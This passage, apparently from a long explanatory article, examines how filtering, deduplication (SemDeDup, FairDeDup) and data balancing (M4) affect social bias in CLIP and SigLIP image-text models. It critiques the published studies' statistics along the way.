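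The audit also found sexual content that DataComp's classifiers had missed. Hong and colleagues checked about 400,000 CommonPool pairs against website categories from the internet company Cloudflare and found 4,104 from sites in its pornography, violence and extremism category. They read the captions and found 211 that were sexually explicit.

The CLIP filter kept 1,038 of the 4,104 pairs but only 11 of the 211 with explicit captions, or 5 percent. This is far below the 30 percent it usually keeps, so the quality filter removed most of the explicit text that the dedicated filter had missed. At the same rate, about 350,000 explicit captions would remain from the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs, although an estimate based on 11 captions could easily be off by half. The team read only English captions from this one website category and didn't look at the images, so the true number of explicit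 pairs is probably higher.

### Bias scores of 131 models

Hong and colleagues examined the data but trained no models on it. Ghate and colleagues studied the models instead. They ran 26 embedding association tests, all about pleasantness, on 131 CLIP-style models trained on 26 datasets, which gave 3,406 effect sizes. They then fitted a regression to estimate how much the training data, the type of encoder, the number of parameters and the number of training pairs each contribute:

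$$d=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{data}}+\beta_{\text{encoder}}+\beta_1\log(\text{parameters})+\beta_2\log(\text{pairs})+u+\varepsilon.$$

Here $d$ is one model's effect size on one test, $u$ is an adjustment for the kind of test, and $\varepsilon$ is the part the regression can't explain. The coefficient $\beta_{\text{data}}$ is the average difference in effect size between models trained on one family of datasets and models trained on Conceptual 12M, a Google dataset of 12 million pairs. Ghate and colleagues chose Conceptual 12M for comparison because they expected it to produce the least bias. The type of encoder had little effect.

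| Training data | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DFN (filtering network) | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
| CommonPool | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
| WebLI | 0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 |
| DataComp | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 |
| OpenAI | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 |

Ghate and colleagues conclude that network-based filtering makes social bias worse, but the coefficient of 0.608 doesn't measure the effect of adding a filtering network to otherwise identical data. Fang and colleagues selected DFN-2B from CommonPool, and the two datasets' coefficients differ by only 0.209, with overlapping confidence intervals. The results also don't clearly separate datasets with a CLIP filter from those without one. LAION used one and MetaCLIP didn't, but their coefficients are nearly the same.

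Conceptual 12M is also an unusual point of comparison because its captions omit people's names, while 8 of the 26 tests use typical names to represent groups. A model trained on it has had little chance to learn associations with those names. Its low scores may therefore partly reflect unfamiliarity with the names rather than fairness to the people who have them.

### Flowers, insects and accuracy

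Eight of the 26 tests don't involve people. They compare flowers with insects, or musical instruments with weapons, and a sensible model should associate the first of each pair more closely with pleasantness. These harmless associations were the strongest, with average effect sizes of 1.34 for flowers and insects and 1.49 for instruments and weapons, compared with 0.36 for gender, 0.25 for race and 0.01 for age.

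The regression has a separate baseline for each kind of test, so these high averages don't directly inflate the coefficients. But it estimates only one coefficient per dataset family across all the tests, so if training on filtered data strengthens a model's association between flowers and pleasantness, that registers as more bias.

If DFN models differed from Conceptual 12M models only on the eight harmless tests, the difference on each would have to be roughly 0.608 × 26/8, or 1.98. That is almost the entire distance from no association to the maximum of 2, so some of the coefficient must come from the tests about people. For the smaller gap between DFN and CommonPool, a difference of about 0.68 on each harmless test would be enough. That is large but possible, so the extra bias of network-filtered data might have little to do with social groups. A separate regression on the 18 tests about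 people would show whether this is so, but the paper doesn't report one.

The paper's finding that bias rises with performance also comes mostly from harmless links. Ghate and colleagues correlated effect sizes with average accuracy on 35 tasks and highlighted nine positive correlations. Eight of these, ranging from 0.44 to 0.82, come from the flower and instrument tests. The ninth, 0.35, is for race when both groups and concepts are represented by images. Most of the other correlations for race and age weren't significant.

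For gender, the two correlations were negative (−0.51 and −0.27). Positive scores favour women, so the association with pleasantness tended to shift towards men in more accurate models. More accurate models therefore tended to have stronger harmless associations and different gender associations, but the results don't support the claim that they are generally more prejudiced.

### Why better worst-group accuracy can coexist with bias

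Sarridis and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about filtering in their 2026 comparison of 194 models. They report that curated data improved accuracy on the hardest group by up to 25 percentage points over unfiltered data of similar size. This result comes from UrbanCars, a test in which the model has to tell city cars from country cars in artificial pictures, even when a city car stands in a rural scene beside a cow. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, an extension of the filtering-network data, averaged 78.7 percent on the hardest group, compared with 54.1 percent for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B.

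The second dataset also seems to have been filtered. Hugging Face's *metaclip h14 fullcc2.5b*, the model card for an encoder trained on 2.5 billion Common Crawl pairs, describes it as a MetaCLIP model. MetaCLIP's developers match captions against a list of words and phrases and limit the number of pairs for each entry. The 25-point gap is therefore probably between two kinds of curation. It also depends heavily on which models are in each group. With the same CommonCrawl data, one encoder scored 27 percent and another 71 percent.

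Other comparisons in the same paper show much smaller differences. DFN-2B scored 62.8 percent on UrbanCars, LAION-2B 62.2 percent and CommonPool's billion-pair version 62.0 percent. On the hair-colour test, the only one about people, DFNDR-2B averaged 78.0 percent and CommonCrawl-2.5B 77.7 percent. So the 25-point advantage is not evidence that filtering treats social groups more fairly.

A filter could improve worst-group accuracy and still strengthen stereotypes, because tests of hair colour or car type have right answers, unlike tests of stereotypes. Removing captions that don't match their images gives a model cleaner examples of "blond" or "pickup", so it can recognise them in unusual settings. If the same filter keeps more pictures of female nurses than of male ones, the model can get better at recognising blond men and also associate nursing more strongly with women.

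Worst-group accuracy can rise while the gap between groups widens. If accuracy rises from 60 to 70 percent for one group and from 80 to 95 percent for another, the gap grows from 20 to 25 points.

### The cost of English-only data

Many developers deliberately remove non-English captions, and a CLIP filter removes many of the rest. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect by training SigLIP models on three versions of Google's WebLI data. One had only English captions, one had captions in all languages, and one had the same images as the second with every caption translated into English. They trained three models on each version and showed each model 10 billion pairs. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent.

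| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Household items at different incomes (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks from 84 countries (GLDv2) | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |

Models trained on English-only data did better on ImageNet, whose images come mostly from a few Western countries, and worse on the other three tests. They sometimes mistook foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as Iran's Milad Tower for Toronto's CN Tower. On Dollar Street, they were right 29.9 percent of the time for the poorest households and 62.4 percent for the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on translated worldwide data reduced the gap to 27.4 points.

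Much of the improvement depended on translation. Without it, worldwide data barely beat English data on household items and on objects from different regions, perhaps because training was spread over many languages. Pouget and colleagues avoided most of the trade-off by training models first on worldwide data and then briefly on English data. These models matched the English-only models on the Western tests and still did better on the others.

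Translation also helps when a developer wants to keep a CLIP filter. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) compared two ways of selecting 30 percent of a pool: filtering the original captions, and translating all captions into English first so that the filter could score captions from all languages. Translating first gave better accuracy on GeoDE in every region, with the largest gain, 5.5 percent, for African images.

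Wang and colleagues, whose 100-billion-pair experiment found that more data didn't reduce stereotypes, also trained models on filtered data. In all five configurations they report, CLIP filtering lowered the average error on Western-oriented classification tests but raised the error on tests of cultural diversity. In one configuration, error fell from 20.4 to 19.5 percent on the Western-oriented tests and rose from 49.5 to 55.0 percent on the cultural diversity tests. These results are stronger evidence than Hong and colleagues' pass rates because they show the filter's effect on trained models.

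These experiments measure how well a model recognises things from different places. Pouget and colleagues explicitly distinguish this from social stereotypes. A model trained on worldwide data might recognise a Nigerian kitchen more reliably and still associate kitchens with women.

Newer datasets drop both the English filter and the CLIP filter. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends MetaCLIP's word lists to 329 languages. The original method discarded about 60 percent of the available pairs because they weren't in English. The new one identifies each caption's language, matches the caption against that language's list, and limits the number of pairs for very common entries. A limit that suits English would be far too high for a language with few captions, so the researchers set each language's limit separately, at the level where pairs about rare concepts make up 6 percent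 of that language's total.

The resulting dataset has about five billion pairs, two billion of them in English. Adding the other languages reduced English accuracy in models up to a fairly large size, but not in a still larger one. According to *Meta CLIP 2*, that larger model beat its English-only counterpart by 0.8 percent on ImageNet. It also processed 2.3 times as many pairs during training, so the gain doesn't come from diversity alone. Like OpenAI's original cap on pairs per query, these limits don't balance men and women within a topic.

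### How deduplication chooses between people

A picture that appears on a hundred websites can enter a dataset a hundred times, and each copy adds to the training loss. The effect of removing duplicates depends on who appears in the pictures that people copy most. Removing 99 copies of a stock photograph of a female nurse weakens the link between women and nursing, while removing copies of a photograph of a male nurse strengthens it.

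Newer methods also remove pictures that are merely similar. SemDeDup, short for semantic deduplication, does this in four steps:

1. Compute an embedding of every image with an existing CLIP model.
2. Sort the embeddings into clusters of similar images.
3. Within each cluster, find groups of images whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, $1-\epsilon$.
4. From each of these groups, keep only the image farthest from the centre of the cluster.

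The clusters make the method practical. Comparing every image in LAION-400M with every other would take about 150 quadrillion comparisons. Comparing images only within 50,000 clusters of equal size takes about three trillion. A larger threshold $\epsilon$ removes more images, because less similar images then count as duplicates.

Two photographs of doctors in similar poses can count as duplicates even if one shows a man and the other a woman. SemDeDup then keeps one of them without considering who is in it. Slyman, Lee and colleagues, in *FairDeDup*, changed only this last choice. They wrote short descriptions of 110 combinations of gender, age, skin tone, race and ethnicity, and averaged the text embeddings of three phrasings of each to get a prototype $P_c$ for each combination $c$. For each group of near-duplicates $G$, the software then computes

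$$c^{*}=\arg\min_{c}\,\bar{s}_c,\qquad x^{*}=\arg\max_{x\in G}\,\cos(x,P_{c^{*}}).$$

Here $\bar{s}_c$ is the average similarity between $P_c$ and the images the software has already kept in that cluster. The software finds the combination with the lowest average, $c^{*}$, and keeps the image $x^{*}$ that is most similar to $P_{c^{*}}$. Suppose there were only two prototypes, and the hospital pictures kept so far had an average similarity of 0.25 with "man" and 0.21 with "woman". If the next three near-duplicates had similarities of 0.19, 0.20 and 0.27 with "woman", the software would keep the third.

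Low similarity is only a rough sign of underrepresentation. If a prototype's wording gives it low scores with nearly every photograph, it would still look underrepresented no matter how many photographs of matching people the software kept.

### Fairness and accuracy after removing half of LAION-400M

Slyman and colleagues trained three CLIP models, one on the 375 million LAION-400M pairs they could still download, one on the half of those pairs selected by SemDeDup, and one on the half selected by FairDeDup. They measured fairness on FACET by comparing how often each model recognised the occupations and other roles of people from two groups. They also measured it on FairFace, using MaxSkew@1000 over 240 search queries with the dataset's mix of groups as the target. Lower is better in every row except the first.

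| Measure | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, correct label among top five | 89.9% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Gender: average gap in recognition | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Gender: largest gap for any role | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Skin tone: average gap | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Skin tone: largest gap | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Age, middle against young: average gap | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
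| Age, middle against old: average gap | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| Gender: search skew | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| Race: search skew | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Age: search skew | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |

Removing half the data hardly affected ImageNet accuracy. SemDeDup worsened all three gender scores, had mixed effects on skin tone and reduced the racial skew in search. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on every measure of gender, skin tone and race in the table, but for gender it mostly just brought the model back to about where it had been with all the data. It also made two of the three age scores worse than they were with either SemDeDup or the full data.

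Many of these differences are small, and each column comes from a single model, so another training run might change some of them. The largest gaps are especially unreliable because Slyman and colleagues included a role if at least 25 people from each group had it, and with so few people the standard error of a gap can be as high as 0.14. The difference between SemDeDup's 0.346 and FairDeDup's 0.298 is much smaller than that. Each model made 16 passes through its dataset, so the models trained on half the data also had half as much training. The full-data model therefore differs from the others in both the amount of training and the mix of people.

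In a smaller experiment, Slyman and colleagues measured directly who SemDeDup and FairDeDup remove. They ran both methods on the FACET photographs, whose gender, skin tone and age labels come from human annotators, and repeated the process ten times. People labelled as women, non-binary or another gender made up 32.9 percent of the original data, 31.9 percent after SemDeDup and 32.3 percent after FairDeDup. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant but small, with FairDeDup reducing the loss from 1.0 to 0.6 percentage points.

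FairDeDup also processes each cluster separately, which prevents it from compensating for missing female doctors by keeping extra female nurses. But if the clustering step puts male and female dancers in different clusters, the software can't balance them against each other. And because it only chooses among near-duplicates, it keeps all photographs that have none, whatever mix of people they show.

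## Balancing the data so that gender and occupation are unrelated

FairDeDup considers who is in a picture only when it chooses between near-duplicates, whereas data balancing applies to the whole dataset. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues wrote a balancing algorithm called Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4) and trained more than 150 CLIP-style models to test its effects. As far as they knew, nobody had tested balancing on image-text data at that scale.

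### A hundred photographs

Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs, 60 of men and 40 of women, and 24 of the men and 4 of the women are engineers. The representation bias (the distance between a group's share and its target share) is 0.10 if the target is an even split. The association bias (the gap between groups in how often a concept appears) is 24/60 − 4/40, or 0.30. Removing 20 of the photographs of male engineers brings both biases to zero.

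| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 40 |
| Women | 40 | 40 |
| Male engineers | 24 | 4 |
| Female engineers | 4 | 4 |
| All engineers | 28 | 8 |
| Representation bias | 0.10 | 0 |
| Association bias | 0.30 | 0 |

Removing fewer than 20 photographs would not balance the dataset. Once there are as many men as women, there must also be as many male engineers as female ones, and the dataset has only 4 female engineers. The removed photographs don't have to be offensive, badly captioned or duplicated, so a content filter, a quality filter and deduplication could all keep every one of them.

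This leaves the model with only 8 pictures of engineers to learn from, instead of 28. Adding 20 photographs of female engineers would balance the dataset just as well, with 60 men, 60 women and 24 engineers of each gender. But a web crawl may not contain those photographs, and M4 can only select from existing examples.

### Labels from the image and the caption

M4 balances the data using gender and occupation labels for each example. To produce these labels, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran an image classifier on the pictures and used text patterns to search the captions for words such as "woman" and "judge". Either source can miss something the other detects. For one picture of a surfer, the classifier detected a sport but no gender, while the caption mentioned a man but matched no occupation, so the link between men and sport appeared only when the two were combined.

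The researchers kept the image labels and caption labels separate because combining them can hide bias, as they show with an example of eight image-text pairs. According to the image labels, half of the people in a group have a certain occupation and nobody else does. According to the captions, nobody in the group has it, but three of the five other people do. If a label counts whenever it appears in either source, the occupation appears in exactly half of the examples for both groups, and the bias seems to be zero. But the image encoder learns from the pictures and the text encoder from the captions, and each of these sources is skewed. M4 therefore removes the correlation for every combination of labels, including gender in the image with occupation in the caption.

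Balancing each source's labels separately does not always give a stronger guarantee than merging them, although Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argue that it does. Suppose two sources each mark half of the men and half of the women as doctors, and they mark the same men but different women. Every separate comparison is balanced, but a merged label would mark half of the men and all of the women. This pattern is unlikely in real data, and label errors are probably a bigger problem. M4 balances the labels, so any mistakes the classifier makes more often for one gender remain in the balanced dataset.

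### The two constraints

M4 gives each example a weight $q$. In the experiments, $q$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the probability of keeping the example. The weights have to satisfy two constraints, one for each kind of bias:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\,q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,]\bigr|\le\epsilon_R,\qquad \bigl|\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\,q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r\,]\bigr|\le\epsilon_D.$$

As before, $s_k$ is 1 if group $k$ appears in the example, $\pi_k$ is the target share for that group, and $y_r$ is 1 if concept $r$ appears. The small numbers $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$ set how much imbalance the developer will tolerate. The left-hand constraint must hold for every group, and the right-hand one for every group-concept pair.

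In the set of 100 photographs, let $s$ be 1 for men and $\pi$ be 0.5. Each man contributes 0.5 to the average and each woman −0.5. If every photograph has a weight of 1, the representation constraint is (60 − 40) × 0.5 / 100, or 0.10. The association constraint includes only the engineers and is (24 − 4) × 0.5 / 100, which is also 0.10. Giving each male engineer a weight of 1/6 and everyone else a weight of 1 makes both expressions zero. The 24 male engineers then have a total weight of 4, which is the number of male engineers in the balanced dataset.

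For web data, the target share is usually well below half because many images show no people. In a demonstration of M4, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues set the target to 12 percent for men and 12 percent for women.

### How M4 chooses the weights

Many sets of weights can satisfy the constraints. M4 looks for the one that changes the dataset least, by minimising

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[u\,(q-\eta)^2\bigr]+V\cdot(\text{total violation of the constraints}),$$

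where $\eta$ is the share of the data that the developer wants to keep and the weights must average $\eta$. The utility $u$ is optional. It lets a developer mark some examples as more valuable, for instance because the image is sharper. The number $V$ sets the penalty for breaking a constraint. M4 uses a penalty because the constraints may be impossible to satisfy all at once. It uses fractional weights because deciding exactly which examples to keep is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method could do it for billions of examples.

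The best weight for an example turns out to be

$$q=\min\Bigl\{Q,\ \max\Bigl\{0,\ \eta-\frac{v\cdot a+\mu}{u}\Bigr\}\Bigr\}.$$

Here $Q$ is the highest weight allowed, the vector $a$ records how much the example adds to each constraint, $v$ holds a penalty for each constraint, and $\mu$ keeps the average weight at $\eta$. M4 learns the penalties by going through the examples one at a time. If the examples so far include too many male engineers, the penalty on that combination rises, and later examples of male engineers get lower weights. The number of examples M4 needs depends on the number of groups and concepts, not on the size of the dataset, which makes it practical for web data.

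The photographs show how the formula works if weights may exceed 1. Let the average weight be 1 and every photograph be equally useful. The solution is then

$$q=1-\Bigl[\tfrac53\,\bigl(s-\tfrac12\bigr)\,y-\tfrac16\Bigr],$$

which gives each male engineer a weight of 1/3, each female engineer a weight of 2, and everyone else a weight of 7/6. The 24 male engineers and the 4 female engineers now have a total weight of 8 each, and men and women have a total weight of 50 each. Engineers make up 16 percent of the reweighted data, compared with 10 percent after dropping photographs, but half of their weight comes from pictures of only four women.

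In their experiments, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues capped the weights at 1 and dropped examples, citing earlier evidence that this tends to work better than reweighting. They kept 90 percent of the data, the most they could while still satisfying the constraints. In the set of 100 photographs, the maximum is 80 percent.

They also compared M4 with older methods on ordinary tables of data, a much simpler setting in which a model predicts a single outcome. On a dataset of 48,842 people's incomes, a classifier trained without correction had a gap of 18.6 percentage points between men and women in how often it predicted a high income. Balancing the training data with M4 removed about half of the gap, leaving 9.1 points, while the error rate rose from 14.5 to 15.6 percent. Methods that changed the classifier's training or its outputs reduced the gap to about one point, with error rates of 16.4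 to 19.9 percent.

### What balancing did to the default gender

For the main experiment, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used the English part of Google's WebLI and made three versions of it:

- the original data
- a balanced version, with equal numbers of men and women and no correlation between gender and occupation
- a version that was also balanced for 42 proxies, which are concepts that might keep gender and occupation linked indirectly.

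The team trained each CLIP model on a billion image-text pairs. They varied encoder size and embedding length, and trained three models with different random seeds for each setup.

They measured representation bias as a model's average preference for "man" over "woman" on ImageNet photographs. Training on more of the original data didn't reduce this preference, but balancing did. Adding the proxies helped further, particularly for models with long embeddings and a lot of training data. This makes sense because the test uses pictures of objects. If the training data links cars and tools to men, a photograph of a car will push the model towards "man", and balancing cars and tools reduces that push.

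The team also switched datasets partway through training to find out how quickly a model learns or loses a bias. Some models had balanced data for the first 10 or 90 percent of training and the original data for the rest, and others had them in the reverse order. For representation bias, the data at the end of training mattered most, even when it made up only the last tenth. A developer can therefore correct an existing model's default with a short final round of training on balanced data. However, training a balanced encoder a little further on ordinary web data could bring the default back.

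### What it did to stereotypes about jobs

The team measured association bias by comparing occupation labels for men and women on FairFace, UTKFace and MIAP, which shows people in everyday scenes. Models that trained for longer on the original data had more association bias, probably because they had more time to learn its stereotypes. The bias fell gradually as the share of training on balanced data increased, and it made little difference whether the balanced data came first or last. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the data from the start.

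The difference may arise because a default is a single preference, so a small shift in the embeddings of "man" and "woman" changes it for every picture. Stereotypes about jobs involve many separate links, and a model may need many examples of each occupation to change them all.

Adding the proxies made association bias worse than it was when only gender and occupation were balanced. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think that the constraints compete when M4 can't satisfy all of them. In the set of photographs, suppose that none of the engineers is at a computer, but 18 of the other men and 6 of the other women are. Balancing computers as well as engineers then leaves at most 56 of the 100 photographs, 28 of men and 28 of women. A developer who insists on keeping 80 has to accept some imbalance. M4 spreads that imbalance over the constraints according to the penalties, so the engineers may remain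 partly unbalanced.

The proxies may also have been poor choices. The team asked a language model for objects that might connect gender with an occupation, and its suggestions included briefcases for managers and benches for judges. In web photographs, a bench is more likely to be in a park than in a courtroom. Each unhelpful proxy still adds constraints to M4.

Models trained on the three versions of the data showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy when labeling photographs as "man" or "woman". This doesn't prove that their accuracy was identical, but it makes it unlikely that the bias fell after balancing only because the models could no longer tell men from women.

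### Better classification, worse search

Balancing improved image classification on average but worsened retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. Both effects were statistically significant (p < 0.00001), though the gains in classification could be small. On Caltech, a collection of object photographs, accuracy rose from 88.9 percent with the original data to 89.2 percent with balanced data and 89.6 percent with proxies.

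To explain the difference, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared the data before and after balancing. Caption length, the kinds of words used and the match between image and caption had hardly changed, but an object detector found about 25 percent fewer adults in the balanced data. M4 drops mostly pictures of people, because those create the imbalance, so the remaining objects make up a larger share of the training data.

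ImageNet and similar tests contain few labels for people, so a model that has seen more objects does better on them. In contrast, about 40 percent of the images in COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs, have a caption that mentions a person. This figure is slightly too high because the team counted captions with a keyword list that also matched some without people. The team's examples include a cat that grooms itself, a mother elephant, and a dog and a cat sharing a "moment", which contains "mom".

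They tested the explanation by dropping pictures of people at random, without balancing the data. Classification improved and retrieval got worse, just as with M4. Retrieval therefore seems to get worse because the data contains fewer people, not because men and women are balanced. A developer could in principle avoid this decline by finding more pictures of people in rare combinations of gender and occupation, like the 20 extra female engineers.

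The team also tried keeping every example and making the captions gender-neutral, for instance by replacing "female" with "person". This nearly removed the effect on accuracy, but it wouldn't balance the images, so a model could still learn to associate nursing with women from the pictures.

### Balancing with SigLIP

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also trained two SigLIP models on 10 billion examples each, one with balancing (including proxies) and one without. They first removed pairs whose image and caption matched poorly. SigLIP's scores for single labels aren't reliable probabilities, so they changed the test for association bias. They chose a photograph of a man and one of a woman at random, and had the model pick the one that better fitted an occupation. The score is the largest gap for any occupation between how often the model picked the man and how often it picked the woman. The retrieval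 figures are the percentage of searches that returned a correct result in the top five.

| Measure (%) | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Association bias, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Association bias, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Association bias, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| ImageNet, ten labelled examples per class | 70.7 | 71.4 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 86.0 | 87.1 |
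| COCO, finding the image | 73.4 | 73.7 |
| Flickr, finding the caption | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Flickr, finding the image | 94.3 | 94.9 |

A score of 38.8 means that for the most biased occupation, the model picked one gender 69 percent of the time and the other 31 percent. After balancing, the split was 65 to 35. The bias fell by 23 percent on FairFace, 12 percent on UTKFace and 28 percent on MIAP, so at least 70 percent remained on every test. Because the score covers only the most biased occupation, the average effect across occupations could have been larger or smaller.

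This time balancing didn't hurt retrieval, and all six accuracy scores rose slightly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues attribute this to cleaner data and a better model design. But the SigLIP models also trained on ten times as many examples as the CLIP models, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes. Only one model was trained on each dataset, so differences of half a point could also be due to chance. The results suggest that balancing can reduce stereotypes about jobs without a noticeable loss of accuracy, at least for a well-trained model on filtered data. The researchers say balancing isn't enough to ensure fair behaviour in applications, and they recommend combining it with corrections during or after training.

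### SigLIP 2

Google then applied M4's filtering to the training data of SigLIP 2 to reduce representation bias and association bias. The table gives the representation bias that Tschannen and colleagues report for SigLIP and SigLIP 2 encoders of the same size and image resolution.

| Image encoder | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 86 million parameters | 35.6% | 19.4% |
| Large, 303 million | 35.5% | 7.3% |
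| So400m, 400 million | 33.3% | 7.4% |
| So400m, compared with a multilingual SigLIP | 37.3% | 7.2% |

A bias of 35.5 percent means that the large SigLIP model, when choosing between "man" and "woman" for random images, gave "man" an average probability of 0.855. A bias of 7.3 percent means that the favoured gender got an average probability of 0.573, which is much closer to an even 0.5.

We can't attribute the whole improvement to the filter, because Google changed much else at the same time. SigLIP 2 was also trained to write captions, to locate objects from descriptions and, in the last fifth of training, to predict hidden parts of images. It has a new text vocabulary, and a tenth of its data comes from web pages in languages other than English. To isolate the filter's effect, we would need a SigLIP 2 model trained without it, which Tschannen and colleagues don't report.

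Training on many languages is unlikely to explain the drop by itself. The multilingual SigLIP in the table was trained without M4, and its bias was 37.3 percent, slightly more than that of the English models. The M4 experiments also showed that balancing reduces this kind of bias. The filter is therefore probably the main cause, but it is unknown how many of the 28 points it accounts for.

The base model improved much less than the others. Tschannen and colleagues attribute this to size, since larger models tend to have less representation bias. But among the original SigLIP models, size made almost no difference. Unlike the larger ones, the smallest SigLIP 2 models had an extra round of training on 4 billion examples that a larger model helped to select. This round was a tenth as long as the main training, similar to the final stage that was enough to change the default in the M4 experiments.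 It could have brought some of the bias back if its examples were less balanced than the rest, but the SigLIP 2 report doesn't describe the mix of people in the selected examples.

The report also gives no figure for association bias, although reducing it was one of the filter's two aims. The published improvement is in the model's default gender, the bias that responds most readily to balancing, and doesn't show whether SigLIP 2 still links nurses with women or engineers with men. The other fairness figure concerns household items from richer and poorer homes. The largest gap in accuracy between income levels fell only slightly, from 32.0 to 31.1 percentage points for the large model. This is unsurprising, because balancing gender doesn't add pictures of poorer homes.

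### Crime associations in several languages

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) independently tested SigLIP 2 in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, an audit of four multilingual CLIP-style models. They translated a set of labels into ten languages, had bilingual speakers check the translations, and used the models to label photographs from FairFace and PATA. In one test, the possible labels included one about a criminal, descriptions of the person, and descriptions of animals. Other tests used pairs such as "powerful" and "powerless" or "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". The bias score is again the relative gap between groups, averaged over all pairs of groups for race.

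Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that SigLIP 2 reduces biases about power and trustworthiness but keeps the crime associations of English-language models and strengthens them in languages with few captions. In Xhosa, a South African language, the racial skew for crime reached 42.12 on FairFace.

That number should be read with care, because relative gaps between small rates are unstable. The audit also reports how often SigLIP 2 labelled faces as criminal in each language. Since FairFace's test images include equal numbers of men and women, this rate and the gender skew together give the approximate gap between men and women in percentage points. The table shows seven of the ten languages.

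| Language of the labels | Faces labelled criminal | Gender skew | Gap between men and women | Racial skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 36.5% | 0.93 | 23 points | 0.59 |
| Finnish | 85.4% | 0.21 | 16 points | 0.21 |
| Hindi | 11.4% | 0.94 | 7 points | 5.40 |
| English | 18.6% | 0.44 | 7 points | 1.22 |
| Farsi | 2.5% | 3.16 | 3 points | 4.40 |
| French | 6.9% | 0.55 | 3 points | 5.58 |
| Xhosa | 2.0% | 3.24 | 2 points | 42.12 |

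Ranking the languages by the gap between genders in percentage points nearly reverses the order. Xhosa has the highest gender skew in the table but the smallest gap, because the model labelled only about 0.7 percent of one gender and 3.2 percent of the other as criminals. Finnish has the lowest skew, yet the model labelled most people of both genders as criminals. The skew also doesn't show which gender had the higher rate.

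The racial figure for Xhosa is especially sensitive to small changes in the count. A rate of 2.0 percent is about 215 of the 10,954 photographs, spread over seven groups. An average skew of 42 seems possible only if at least one group had about one photograph with the label, and a second would roughly halve that group's ratios. The English figure is also uncertain because the audit gives 1.22 in one table and 0.49 in another. There is good evidence that SigLIP 2 still makes unequal crime associations, since they appear in every language, but much weaker evidence that they are worst where captions are scarce.

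The audit also can't show whether the filter made these associations better or worse, because it didn't include the original SigLIP. The nearest comparison in English is with an encoder trained on LAION data without balancing. On FairFace, that encoder's gender skew was 0.45 for crime and 0.02 for power, nearly the same as SigLIP 2's 0.44 and 0.02. The audit also used a base-size SigLIP 2, one of the models that improved least on default gender.

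In the 2024 experiments, M4 balanced gender against occupations and objects. It does nothing about groups and concepts that aren't on its list, so it is unlikely to have removed links between race and crime. The text patterns that label captions would also need a version for each language, and Tschannen and colleagues don't describe any.

Adding crime words and ethnic groups to the list might not be enough, because M4's constraints, like the definitions of bias behind them, measure differences rather than ratios. Suppose a group appears in 2 percent of examples, and a crime word accompanies 0.5 percent of its pictures but only 0.05 percent of the others. If the group's target is its current share, the value limited by the association constraint starts at about 0.00009, compared with 0.10 for the engineers. Unless the tolerance is smaller than that, the data already satisfy the constraint,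 and M4 does not remove the link. To remove it, a developer would have to set a far stricter tolerance for rare words than for common occupations.

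## Why associations survive when the direct link is removed

A model can learn an association that the developer tried to remove, even when the training data satisfy every balancing constraint. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced gender against occupation before training SigLIP, yet at least 70 percent of the job bias they measured remained. Some of the remaining bias may come from other concepts that connect men or women with certain jobs, and some from attributes that the labels missed or got wrong. Images and captions can also have opposite biases that cancel out when a developer counts them together.

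### Pilots, men and machines

A model may still associate pilots more with men than with women after a developer has balanced the data so that "pilot" appears equally often with each. Cockpits resemble machines, and machines may appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data. In this example from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, "machine" is the proxy.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the embedding of "pilot" combine two unrelated directions:

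$$\text{pilot}=0.6\,\text{machine}+0.8\,\text{uniform}.$$

Suppose the embedding of "pilot" is 0.6 times that of "machine" plus 0.8 times that of "uniform", where those two embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles. "Pilot" then also has length 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A concept's gender association is its average cosine similarity with photographs of men minus its average similarity with photographs of women. Because all three embeddings have length 1, their associations combine with the same weights as the embeddings. If "machine" has an association of 0.10 and "uniform" has none, "pilot" has an association of 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.06. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 14 at the start of training, so a difference of 0.06 more than doubles the odds of the label "pilot" against a neutral alternative.

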